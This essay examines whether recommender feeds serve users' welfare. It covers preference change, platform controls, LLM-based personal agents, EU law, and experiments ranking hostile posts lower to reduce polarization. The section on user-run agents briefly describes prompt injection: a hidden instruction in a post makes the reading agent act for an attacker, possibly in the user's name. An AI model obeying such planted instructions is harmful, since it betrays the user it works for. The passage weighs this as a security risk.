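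Khosrowi and Beck outline a research programme that would give the field a sound theory of welfare. They do not conclude that preferences can never justify a recommender system. Even without a sound welfare theory, defenders of feeds have several replies.

One defence is that only some preferences count. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that people are better off when their informed preferences are satisfied, meaning the ones they can form with accurate information and careful judgement. This standard is less demanding than asking what they would want if they knew everything. It would probably rule out the converted Bob's wishes, since they depend on falsehoods. It helps less with Fernando, who knows exactly what he wants now and what he will want later. A company that learns from clicks can't use this defence unless it can tell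 informed preferences from the rest.

Defenders could also make the weaker claim that preferences are evidence of what is good for people, as long as people seek their own benefit and judge it well. A feed could then be useful without any theory of what welfare is. But if the feed has changed what someone wants, her liking the feed now is weaker evidence that it is good for her.

An experiment gives this reply some support in simple cases. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, measured people's preferences and then gave them choices with personalized recommendations. When the algorithm was designed only to benefit the user, people chose options they valued more. So serving people's preferences can help them when those preferences are measured independently beforehand. A feed that learns Helen's preferences from her reactions to its own posts lacks such a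 measure.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest giving up a fixed target. They argue that people form preferences partly through using technology, so designers should take care over how preferences change. They want changes to be coherent, based on accurate beliefs, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection, and to leave people more capable of acting for themselves. This fits Helen's situation better than any rule that serves only one version of her. But someone still has to decide what counts as a good change and what to do when the standards conflict. The reluctant poet could understand himself perfectly, endorse his ambition on reflection and still be miserable after achieving it.

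Carroll and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that helping people acceptably may not require a theory of what is best for them. Parents, teachers and friends mostly help people through change tolerably well without having settled whose wishes count. Societies also hold elections, even though theorists have proved that no voting rule can meet every reasonable demand. A company could similarly rule out the worst objectives, avoid large changes that people would find hard to reverse, and accept that some cases have no right answer.

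This is the most convincing reply, because nobody expects a good teacher to have a complete theory of welfare. But a teacher's help is acceptable because she usually knows what she is trying to change in her pupils, can see when it is going badly, and has to answer to their parents. The companies that run feeds mostly do not measure how their users' views change. They also seldom tell users that their views could change, so continued use of a feed is poor evidence that people find its influence acceptable.

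## How much control users have and should have

A company could avoid choosing between Helen's past and present wishes by letting her run the feed herself. All the large platforms now offer some control. These were the main kinds in 2026:

| Control | Examples |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed | "Following" on X, Instagram and Bluesky; "Subscriptions" on YouTube |
| Rejecting an item | "Not interested" on X, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube |
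| Topic settings | "Your Algorithm" on Instagram, "Manage Topics" on TikTok, "Snooze Topics" on X |
| Reset | Clearing recommendations on Instagram or TikTok; deleting the watch history on YouTube |
| Written instructions | Typed topics on Instagram; prompts that X has tried out in prototypes |
| Feeds built by others | Custom feeds on Bluesky, such as MySky |

### What the controls change and who uses them

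Companies publish little about how many people use these settings. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, say that typically a small minority do. Outside evidence suggests that the number varies a lot between controls.

About a quarter of the American X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023 were already using the chronological feed, although Twitter had made "For You" the default tab that January. Fortune (2023) called the decision extremely unpopular, and the company soon changed the website to open on the tab the user had last used. Choosing the chronological feed immediately changes what people see, but switching X's algorithm off for seven weeks did not move their opinions back.

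The "not interested" button is harder to judge because the two main studies of it on YouTube disagree. *Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used recommendations collected from more than 20,000 volunteers. Pressing "not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), by Liu, Wu and Resnick, used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Pressing "not interested" repeatedly removed 88% of that topic from their home pages but had little effect on the recommendations shown beside a video.

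The accounts in the second study had short histories and used the button far more persistently than most people would. So its result is probably close to the button's maximum effect, and Mozilla's is closer to what an ordinary user gets. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that 44% did not know the button existed. Of those who knew about it, 83% had used it. That is nearly half of the whole sample, but some of them may have pressed it only once rather than using it regularly to manage their feeds.

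Topic settings are a newer form of control. Since December 2025, Instagram has shown users an AI-written summary of the topics it infers they like and let them type in what they want to see more or less of. By June 2026 the settings covered the whole app, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). TikTok's version offers only broad preset categories, according to WeRSM's *Instagram’s New ‘Your Algorithm’ Tool Lets You Edit Your Reels Recommendations*.

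In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter asked Instagram's tool for snowboarding and was surprised at how quickly the feed adjusted, although it labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. One reporter's test can't show whether the change lasts, and rejected topics came back in the TikTok experiment. Instagram's tool also does not let users ask for fewer advertisements. Social Media Today predicts that few people will bother with Instagram's settings, but that is a journalist's guess.

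X introduced two topic controls in April 2026. Paying subscribers can add timelines on more than 75 subjects, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026), and users can "snooze" a topic such as politics, but only for 24 hours at a time. The company has also built prototypes in which the Grok model turns a typed request, such as "more funny content, less politics", into a set of sliders.

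Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, explained in June why the company had not released these settings. He doubted that people could use them to express what they want, and that X could produce the right feed even if they expressed it perfectly. He also didn't know whether X should override someone's decision to avoid news and politics when there is an earthquake or a terrorist attack (Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026)).

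Bluesky gives users the most control, because it lets outsiders build feeds that users can subscribe to. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes MySky, a feed that Renée DiResta built with Jonathan Stray. Its settings panel shows every stage of the ranking. Users set what share of their feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, subjects they have liked before, and popular posts. They then choose how heavily to weight posts that are likely to get a reaction and posts that are constructive.

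More than 60,000 people use MySky each day. Its makers don't say how many of these users have moved a slider, and they acknowledge that there is "tremendous power in default settings". A person who subscribes to MySky and changes nothing is relying on two researchers' choices instead of one company's.

### What people say they prefer

In a 2026 survey, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users of social media, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones (YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*).

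Heavy users are younger than other users, and in an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. But age alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Generation Z makes up only 29% of heavy users, according to YouGov. If that 29% had answered like the under-30s in the earlier poll and everyone else like the older adults, heavy users would have preferred chronological feeds by about 49% to 26%. This estimate is rough because the polls come from different years and middle-aged people's preferences may well fall in between.

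Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. It is just as possible that people who liked algorithmic feeds from the start use them more, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. If use creates the preference, heavy users' satisfaction is poor evidence that the feed suited them to begin with.

The forced choice also doesn't show how many people like both kinds of feed. When YouGov asked about each separately in *Social Media Preferences*, 76% of people called chronological display good and 48% said the same of algorithmic display, so at least 24% called both good. They may be best served by an easy way to switch between the two, depending on whether they want to catch up with friends or find something new.

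### Sliders for values

Topics are a crude way of describing what someone wants, since two posts about immigration can have opposite effects on a reader. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, tested whether people could instead control a feed through Schwartz's 19 values. A language model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The software then calculated

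score = Σ wᵥ × sᵥ

where sᵥ is the post's rating for value v and wᵥ is a weight between −1 and 1. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement −0.5. An appeal for blood donors rated 5 for caring and 0 for achievement scores 5. A colleague's announcement of an award for volunteering, rated 3 and 4, scores 3 − 2 = 1 and appears lower down.

In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The software re-ranked posts from each person's For You feed by one of that person's top values, and the participant picked which of two unlabelled feeds contained more of that value. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time, and 37% of them got all four rounds right, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. They recognized caring in 90% of trials, but avoiding upsetting others in only 47%.

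In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could adjust only one slider, others up to five, and others all 19. Those who changed one value later recognized their own feed 73% of the time, versus 62% for those who changed more than one. Moving still more sliders did not make recognition significantly worse. People allowed to use every slider did not report significantly more effort, though some complained of having too many options. Some people with a limit complained of having too few.

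For the 47 people who could use all the sliders, the weights they set matched the values in their questionnaires moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.39. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* also reports that the order of posts in their feeds was almost unrelated to X's order (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1), and concludes that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because shuffling the posts at random would also have produced a figure near zero.

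The experiments show that people can steer a feed by values and notice the result, but not that they are happier with such a feed after a month or would keep adjusting it without being paid. The posts all came from X's For You feed, so the sliders could only rearrange what X had already selected.

A longer list of values may help users say what they want. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that re-ranks a user's X feed by any of 78 values, taken from psychology and from research on online communities. In a study with 257 people, those with the full list could describe what they wanted more precisely than those restricted to one established set of values. To keep the list manageable, the extension first asks users to choose from five values.

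But Kolluri and colleagues had to leave out diversity of content, because no single post can be diverse. MySky's limits on repeated authors and topics deal with part of this problem, because they apply to the feed as a whole.

### An agent that chooses for the user

Lazar and colleagues propose replacing the sliders with a conversation. Helen might tell a language model that she wants the strongest arguments about immigration from both sides, no more than five political posts a day, and anything important from her friends. As her agent, the model would search several platforms, blogs and news sites and put together a single feed.

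Such an agent would need a written record of her preferences that she could read and correct, a record of what it had already shown her, a way to find new material, and a model that could match the material to her wishes. It could respect a request for balance because it would keep track of the whole feed. She could also ask why it had chosen a post. Lazar (2024) calls such agents "Attention Guardians" in *Frontier AI Ethics*.

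The main argument for user-run agents is that they could reduce platforms' power over what people see. Today's recommender systems understand posts and people largely by recording what huge numbers of users do, which favours the biggest platforms and requires constant surveillance. A language model can tell what a post is about by reading it, so an agent could work without those records, and a user could run one that no platform controlled. If everybody did this, Musk could change X's ranking without deciding what anyone saw.

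Lazar and colleagues discuss many objections and think none of them is fatal. Running a language model on every post costs more than conventional ranking, though the cost is falling. People may not want the work of instructing an agent, and the researchers admit they have no easy solution to this. If agents do all the reading, platforms could become deserted, and people would no longer see what others enjoy. The researchers think the fear of filter bubbles is exaggerated, because most people could already shut themselves off from other views but don't.

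Security is a more serious worry. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or post, and a model that reads the page follows it. An attacker could use this to take over Helen's agent, which would hold a detailed description of her values and might be able to act in her name. Lazar and colleagues say that this is not clearly worse than the present situation, but it is worse in one respect, because a compromised recommender system can show her bad posts but can't send messages from her account.

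An agent could also change her more effectively than a feed does, because it would talk with her about what she values, and people often work out what they want in such conversations. The researchers see room for what they call "value-aligned nudging", but an agent that nudges her and then updates its record of her wishes could, like a feed, create the preferences it serves. Being able to read the record helps, as long as she can also compare it with earlier versions. The agent's explanations may not protect her, since the reasons a model gives are not always the ones that produced its choice.

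Who runs the agent may matter most. Lazar and colleagues expected platforms to adopt language models while keeping their data and power, and the Grok timelines on X and the AI summaries on Instagram fit that prediction. Lazar also expected big platforms to stop outside agents from browsing on a user's behalf. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires some large companies to let rival services connect to theirs, but so far this applies only to messaging.

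### What European law requires

Two articles of the Digital Services Act give users in the EU rights over recommender systems.

Article 27 applies to online platforms, apart from most small companies. A platform's terms and conditions must explain in plain language the main parameters of its recommender systems, including which criteria matter most in deciding what people see, and why. They must also describe any options for changing those parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the app where the recommendations appear.

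Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests. The article covers X, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but Bluesky is far too small.

These duties are narrow. Article 27 doesn't require a platform to create any controls. Article 38 requires one alternative feed, which need not be chronological or the default. TikTok complies by letting Europeans switch to a feed of videos that are popular where they live. That feed doesn't adapt to the user, but it gives her no more control over what she sees.

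The European Commission enforces Article 38 and shares responsibility for Article 27 with national regulators, who supervise smaller platforms on their own. The Commission can accept binding commitments from a company instead of fining it, as it did in June 2025, when the shopping site AliExpress agreed to measures that included clearer information about its recommendations. The Commission fined X that December for breaching other duties, including the duty to give researchers access to data.

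The most direct ruling on user choice came from an Amsterdam court in October 2025. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the feed without profiling hard to find and switched users back to the profiled one when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to keep it in place, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. The case shows that a right to choose a feed can be of little use if the company can reset the choice.

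### Asking before changing someone

All of these controls concern what a user sees. Ashton and Franklin (2022) think users should also have a say in how a feed changes them (*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*).

Ashton and Franklin start from the premise that people welcome some changes and not others. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method penalizes a feed for moving tastes away from where a random feed would have left them. Ashton and Franklin object that this ignores what the user thinks of the change. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. He would welcome a cookery feed that gave him the taste, and no causal study could reveal that without asking him.

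*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that recommender systems should learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone might enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise but wish she liked it. A guilty pleasure such as the film doesn't always need correcting, since a person can disapprove of a taste and have no plans to lose it. The paper adds that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

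People also care about how their preferences change. A man might be happy to become a vegetarian after reading about farming, but not after a feed has quietly made meat look disgusting. Ashton and Franklin call such wishes "preference-change preferences".

They then propose that if a system could predict how a recommendation would change a user's preferences, it could ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this with film ratings, which warn viewers about violence or sex, though ratings describe a film's content and not its effect on the audience. A system could also tell users what it has inferred they like. Someone who had watched a few musicals from the 1970s could then say whether this reflected a real interest or was an accident. Instagram already does something similar with its topic summary, but it asks users only whether they are interested in a topic, not whether they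 want to be.

The proposal depends on predictions that nobody can yet make for individuals. Going by the experiment on X, the platform could have told new users in a notice that the algorithmic feed would raise the share of them with anti-Zelensky views by about seven percentage points, but it could not have told them whose views would change.

That doesn't rule out consent, because patients consent to operations on the same terms. But a surgeon's figures come from trials. To get comparable figures, a platform would have to test each new ranking on volunteers first, and repeat the test when the ranking or the news changed. It would also have to ask for consent to the feed as a whole rather than to each post, because Helen's change of mind came from a year of posts, hardly any of which would have made a difference alone. Many people would accept without reading, as they do with cookie notices.

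Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender could aim to change people's meta-preferences and then get their permission for everything else. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but that something like a serious illness can change them. They say research is needed to find out how easily a feed could do the same. Helen's case suggests that less drastic influences can be enough. Her activists taught her that changing her mind was courageous, which is a lesson about what sort of person to be.

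Changing when Helen is asked doesn't solve this. If she approves after the change, the feed may have produced her approval, and holding her to an earlier answer risks keeping her from changing her mind. Asking her again at intervals, away from the feed and through an organization that gains nothing from her answer, would reduce both problems but not remove either.

Consent in advance also works better for changes in taste than for changes in opinion. A person can sensibly decide that she doesn't want to develop a liking for gambling videos, but it would be odd to decide that she doesn't want to be persuaded about immigration, because she would be refusing to change her mind even if she was wrong. She can reasonably set conditions on how she is persuaded, such as agreeing to see opposing arguments chosen for their quality but refusing posts chosen because they make her angry. This makes preference-change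 preferences, or preferences about how her own preferences change, the most useful part of the proposal, and a company could respect them without predicting what she will end up believing.

### How far control should go

One position is that users should have as much choice as software can give them. Helen knows more about her life than the company does and bears most of the consequences of what she reads. If she doesn't decide, an owner or an official will, and neither is obviously a better judge. As MySky's makers point out, no ranking is free of values, so the company can't claim that its own is neutral.

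Two studies suggest that people's deliberate choices about their feeds are often better than their clicks, though both studies were small or artificial. The young adults whom Kim and colleagues interviewed picked better sources when they built a whole feed than when they reacted to single posts. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiment, people's settings gave the largest boost to posts about the welfare of others. These results weaken the usual objection to user control, which is that people would choose badly, for instance by hiding everything they disagree with. YouTube made a similar point about Mozilla's findings, saying that its buttons deliberately don't remove whole topics or viewpoints because removing them could create echo chambers.

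A stronger objection is that most people won't change the settings. Giving users full choice would then leave the company in control of what most of them see, and the company could excuse this by saying that users were free to change it.

Under another position, the company controls the ranking but may not change people without their consent. No feed could meet that standard literally, so a narrower rule is more workable. A company would need users' permission before running a ranking that it intends, or has good reason to expect, to shift their political or moral views or to create a habit they would find hard to break. This rule would cover the secret boost in the second version of Helen's story. It would do little about effects that nobody has looked for, so it needs to be paired with a separate duty to look for them.

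A third view accepts wide choice but limits it to protect other people, including the user's later self. A girl of 15 who asks for diet videos, or a man who blocks every source that might challenge his new religion, may be making it harder to reconsider. Settings that expire, such as X's 24-hour snooze, would help, but they usually return the user to the feed the company prefers, which Bits of Freedom complained about. It would be better to keep the setting and remind the user of it once or twice a year, showing her some of what she has been missing. There is a case for firmer limits for children, as there is elsewhere in the law.

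The rest of the public also needs protection, because Helen votes and passes on what she reads. Lazar and colleagues note that people may want a healthy public debate but be unable to get one by changing their own feeds, because each person's feed makes almost no difference to the debate. If everyone chooses the feed they enjoy most, the result may be a debate that none of them wanted.

This is a good argument for some regulation, but a weak one for overruling individual users. Nobody has to buy a newspaper they disagree with, even though their ignorance may also affect how they vote. One reader who filters out politics does very little harm, but a default that adds politics to the feeds of a hundred million people, or removes it, can do a great deal, so the public has a much stronger claim to a say in the default than in Helen's own settings. Bier's earthquake is the clearest exception,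 because a warning that reaches her in time may save her life and takes up only a few seconds of a feed she asked to keep free of news. That would not justify overriding her settings for an election, when the company or its owner may have an interest in the result.

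## Feeds designed to make people less hostile

Most people keep the default feed, so its designers decide how it influences them. Some researchers conclude that designers should choose an influence they can defend and build it in. They usually propose reducing affective polarization. Researchers measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

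### How the rankings work

The most direct method is to rank hostile posts lower in the feed. Another method, bridging, raises posts valued by people who usually disagree with each other. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the goal of bridging as more understanding and trust across divides, without trying to end conflict or make everyone believe the same things.

Suppose two posts discuss a town's housing plan, and 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing residents see both. The first gets 90 likes from the left and 10 from the right. The second gets 45 from each. Ranking by likes puts the first on top, by 100 to 90. A simple bridging rule scores each post by its approval in the less favourable group:

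score = min(approval on the left, approval on the right)

The second post now wins by 45 to 10. A third method leaves the existing posts alone and adds news from reliable outlets.

X already uses bridging for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts. Until February 2022, a note needed a large enough share of positive ratings. Since then, X has given more weight to agreement between raters who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the periods before and after the change. Contributors disagreed more afterwards, with the negative share of their interactions rising from 32% to 39%, but they split less cleanly into two partisan camps. X did not assign the new rule at random, so other changes at the platform could explain these results.

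Fewer notes also received a verdict under the bridging rule than under the old one. In a feed, the same caution could hide whole subjects. *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (Milli, Thorburn and colleagues) examined 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging improved the quality of the sources at the top of the ranking but could also push down links about controversial topics. Comparing posts about abortion only with other posts about abortion would reduce this problem.

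### Ten days on X

The best evidence for ranking hostile posts lower comes from *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's For You feed to a language model, which checked the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. About one post in ten expressed at least four of the eight and so counted as hostile.

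The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of one group of 727 people. In a separate group of 529, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds for a random half.

The day after the experiments ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Each interval nearly reaches zero, but the two experiments together are better evidence than either alone because they moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted.

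The researchers compare the size of the effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. Nobody measured whether the effect lasted beyond the following day, so the comparison does not mean that a week of cleaner feeds undid three years of polarization.

One change cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%, yet they moved people's feelings by about the same amount. Perhaps a few hostile posts account for most of the effect. The added posts also matched the reader's own politics, which may have made them more persuasive. The intervals around the estimates are too wide to tell whether either explanation is right.

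In surveys placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling less angry, by 5 points out of 100, and less sad, by almost 4. When the researchers asked afterwards about emotions over the whole week, the differences had disappeared. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts also spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the 2024 version of the paper, the differences in time and likes were small enough to be due to chance.

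Earlier experiments with chronological feeds did not change affective polarization. A chronological feed changes many things at once, whereas this experiment changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility.

### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested whether such effects appear over a longer period and on other platforms. Its organizers held a competition for new rankings, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American volunteers on their computers. The analysis covers 9,386 people. About 28% of participants kept the platforms' own rankings, as a comparison group. The others each got one of these:

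- "Bridging" raised posts and comments that software rated highly for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- "Bridging, less toxicity" did the same but also lowered insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotypes and moral outrage.
- "Diverse approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both an average Democrat and an average Republican to find valuable.
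- "Challenging stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that defied expectations, such as a prominent liberal with doubts about immigration.
- "Added news" inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (interval roughly 0.004 to 0.05), which would move someone in the middle of the group by about one percentile. On average, people rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other, and the rankings narrowed this gap by 1.5 degrees. Taken alone, this change just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

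The table shows how each ranking's users differed from the comparison group. A dagger marks differences that would arise less than one time in twenty if the ranking had no effect.

| Ranking | Polarization (s.d.) | Quality of experience (s.d.) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Bridging, less toxicity | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
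| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Added news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates suggest a fall in polarization, but only two are clearly different from zero, and the experiment was too small to show which ranking works best. For diverse approval, the closest of the five to the housing example, a language model guessed what each side would approve of, and the researchers did not systematically check its guesses. A version based on real approval might do better, so the results don't establish that diverse approval is the weakest form of bridging.

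An index of the quality of people's experience fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall. The index combines questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen content that affected them badly or that they thought was bad for the world. The "added news" and "challenging stereotypes" rankings account for most of the fall. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other side may be "a downer".

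The fall in experience is the better supported of the two results. The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance, and with ten independent tests there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed. Of the two results, only the one for experience stays significant under the strictest common correction for this. That correction may be too strict for polarization, since four of the five rankings were meant to change it.

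The results for time spent were mixed. On average, the paper reports, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. But these averages may not cover all five rankings, because the paper gives almost exactly the same figures for the first two in the table alone. The separate estimates for each ranking are safer to use, and they show that diverse approval cut time on X by about a sixth, from a base of only three minutes a day. The results suggest that a less polarizing feed need not reduce the time users spend, but some versions would.

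The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it could not change what anyone wrote. Politicians and journalists might plausibly write differently if bridging posts reached more people, but they might also learn to write hostile posts that the software misclassifies as thoughtful.

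A feed can show people less toxic content without making their experience worse. In the Bluesky experiment around the 2024 election, one feed limited the reach of the most prolific posters and ranked toxic posts lower. According to Northwestern University, people using this feed saw less toxic content than those using the engagement feed and enjoyed the platform more after the election.

### Agreeing to a change without knowing its direction

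The participants in these experiments had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds, but did not know how. In the screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the researchers said that they would "make small changes to which content you see" and that they wanted to improve people's experience. They did not mention feelings about political parties. After the ten-day experiment, 74% of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience.

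Researchers have a good reason not to tell participants which way they are changing a feed, because people who know an experiment's purpose may give the answers the researchers hope for. The volunteers were also paid and could remove the extension whenever they liked. If a platform redesigned its default feed, ordinary users would have agreed only to the terms of service.

A company would have no scientific reason to hide the purpose of the ranking, and announcing it would be much easier to defend than keeping it secret. But researchers have tested only something close to the secret version, and neither experiment shows that the ranking would still work if users knew its purpose. Someone who learns that her feed is supposed to make her feel warmer towards Republicans may resist, or may not care.

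Grüning and Kamin (2025) broadly favour such designs, but in *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* they set out the objection that the designs are paternalistic. According to this objection, steering people towards good ends is no less manipulative than steering them towards a purchase, and designers who do it assume they know what is best for people.

The word "paternalism" only partly fits. Paternalism means overriding people for their own good, but making Helen less hostile would mainly benefit the people she might otherwise insult or refuse to deal with. We routinely limit what people may do to others. Helen could still object that the company is adjusting her feelings to serve a public purpose nobody has asked her about. Her feelings towards a political party are also much further from harming anyone than an insult is.

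One could answer that hostile posts are a poor basis for judgement. Jeanne Tsai, who worked on the ten-day experiment, says in Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) that such posts can "hijack" people's attention by immediately making them feel bad. If so, seeing fewer of them could leave Helen freer to think about immigration. This supports ranking posts lower when they work by provoking her, but not ranking a calm post lower because its conclusion might make her dislike a party.

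### What follows if no feed is neutral

Defenders of these rankings reply, correctly, that every feed influences people, and conclude that designers cannot avoid responsibility by doing nothing. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking already promoted hostility to the other side, which users had not asked for either.

The reply shows only that a company needs a reason for its current ranking as well as for a new one, not that all influences are equally acceptable. A school has to teach history in some order, and any order will affect what pupils remember, but that doesn't entitle the school to choose the order that favours the governing party.

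How much hostility a ranking removes also matters. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. Removing that excess would mean cutting the engagement feed's outrage by about 27% before the election and 44% afterwards. The ten-day experiment on X cut hostile posts by 91%. The comparison is rough because the platforms and definitions differ, but the X experiment probably removed much more hostility than ranking had added. A company can defend removing what its ranking added as undoing its own influence, but to justify a larger cut, it has to argue that people ought to see less hostility than the accounts they follow produce.

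Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, says in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that the team chose not to remove any posts because of concerns about censorship. Keeping the posts in the feed has some value, since anyone who scrolled far enough could still find them, but exposure fell by 91%, so few people did.

The same software also made people colder towards the other party when the researchers ran it in reverse, so an owner who wanted an angrier public before an election would need to change very little.

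Grüning and Kamin suggest a compromise in which designers pursue social goals but publish those goals, explain how the design serves them, and let people opt out where possible. An opt-out answers much of the objection that such designs are paternalistic, if people know that their feed is designed to serve a social goal.

### Anger that people have reason to feel

A more serious objection is that less hostility is not always an improvement. In *A review and provocation on polarization and platforms*, Kreiss and McGregor (2023) argue that research on polarization often ignores inequality, especially between racial and ethnic groups. When marginalized groups try to gain equality, they often provoke a powerful reaction. A measure of polarization records the resulting conflict without distinguishing people who want equal rights from people who want to deny them those rights.

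Bridging is especially open to this objection. In 1961, the Freedom Riders rode buses through the American South to challenge racial segregation, and a Gallup poll found that 61% of Americans disapproved of what they were doing. A ranking that required approval from both segregationists and their opponents would have shown the Riders' posts to few people.

The rankings that lower hostile posts have a similar problem, because they mostly score the attitudes a post expresses and not whether those attitudes are deserved. For example, a post might accuse a party of protecting a leader who tried to steal an election, and urge readers never to trust or befriend its supporters or cooperate with the party again. That post could easily express four of the eight attitudes and count as hostile, even if the accusation were true. The "less toxicity" ranking also slightly lowers posts for moral outrage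 itself. A post with the maximum outrage score and no other penalties would lose one eighteenth of a point, on a scale where the best possible score is 1.

Designers can reply that the Riders' cause did not depend on contempt for white Southerners, and that a post can condemn an injustice without urging readers to shun half the country. This is often true, and the requirement of four attitudes leaves most angry posts unaffected. But people who have been wronged would still have to restrain themselves more than people who are content with things as they are.

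Hiding anger can also mislead people about how much of it there is. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made people overestimate how common moral and emotional political posts were. A bridging feed corrected the overestimate but led people to underestimate how common some of these posts were. A government that relied on such a feed might not notice a grievance until people protested in the streets.

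The benefits of these feeds are uncertain. People usually justify reducing affective polarization by the expected effects, such as less violence and more respect for democratic rules. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no change in support for violence, and its researchers acknowledge that some scholars see little connection between disliking the other party and rejecting democracy. If the connection is weak, making people feel slightly warmer toward the other party is a small benefit to weigh against interfering with political speech.

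Tech Policy Press' *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* questions whether any numerical measure should govern how citizens deal with each other. That objection applies at least as strongly to engagement, which is also a numerical measure and which nobody chose for its effect on democracy.

### Who should choose the aim

Companies are in the best position to test a ranking and notice when it fails, but they also have an interest in the outcome. If the most useful ranking cut time spent on X by a sixth, as ranking by diverse approval did, it would be odd to trust X with the decision. A company could also present a political preference as civility, which users would find hard to detect.

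Regulators, unlike companies, do not lose advertising revenue when people scroll less. But people often direct their anger at the government, and an official with the power to rank "hostile" posts lower could use it to protect ministers. It is safer to have regulators audit companies, checking that each one pursues the aim it has announced and measuring the side effects.

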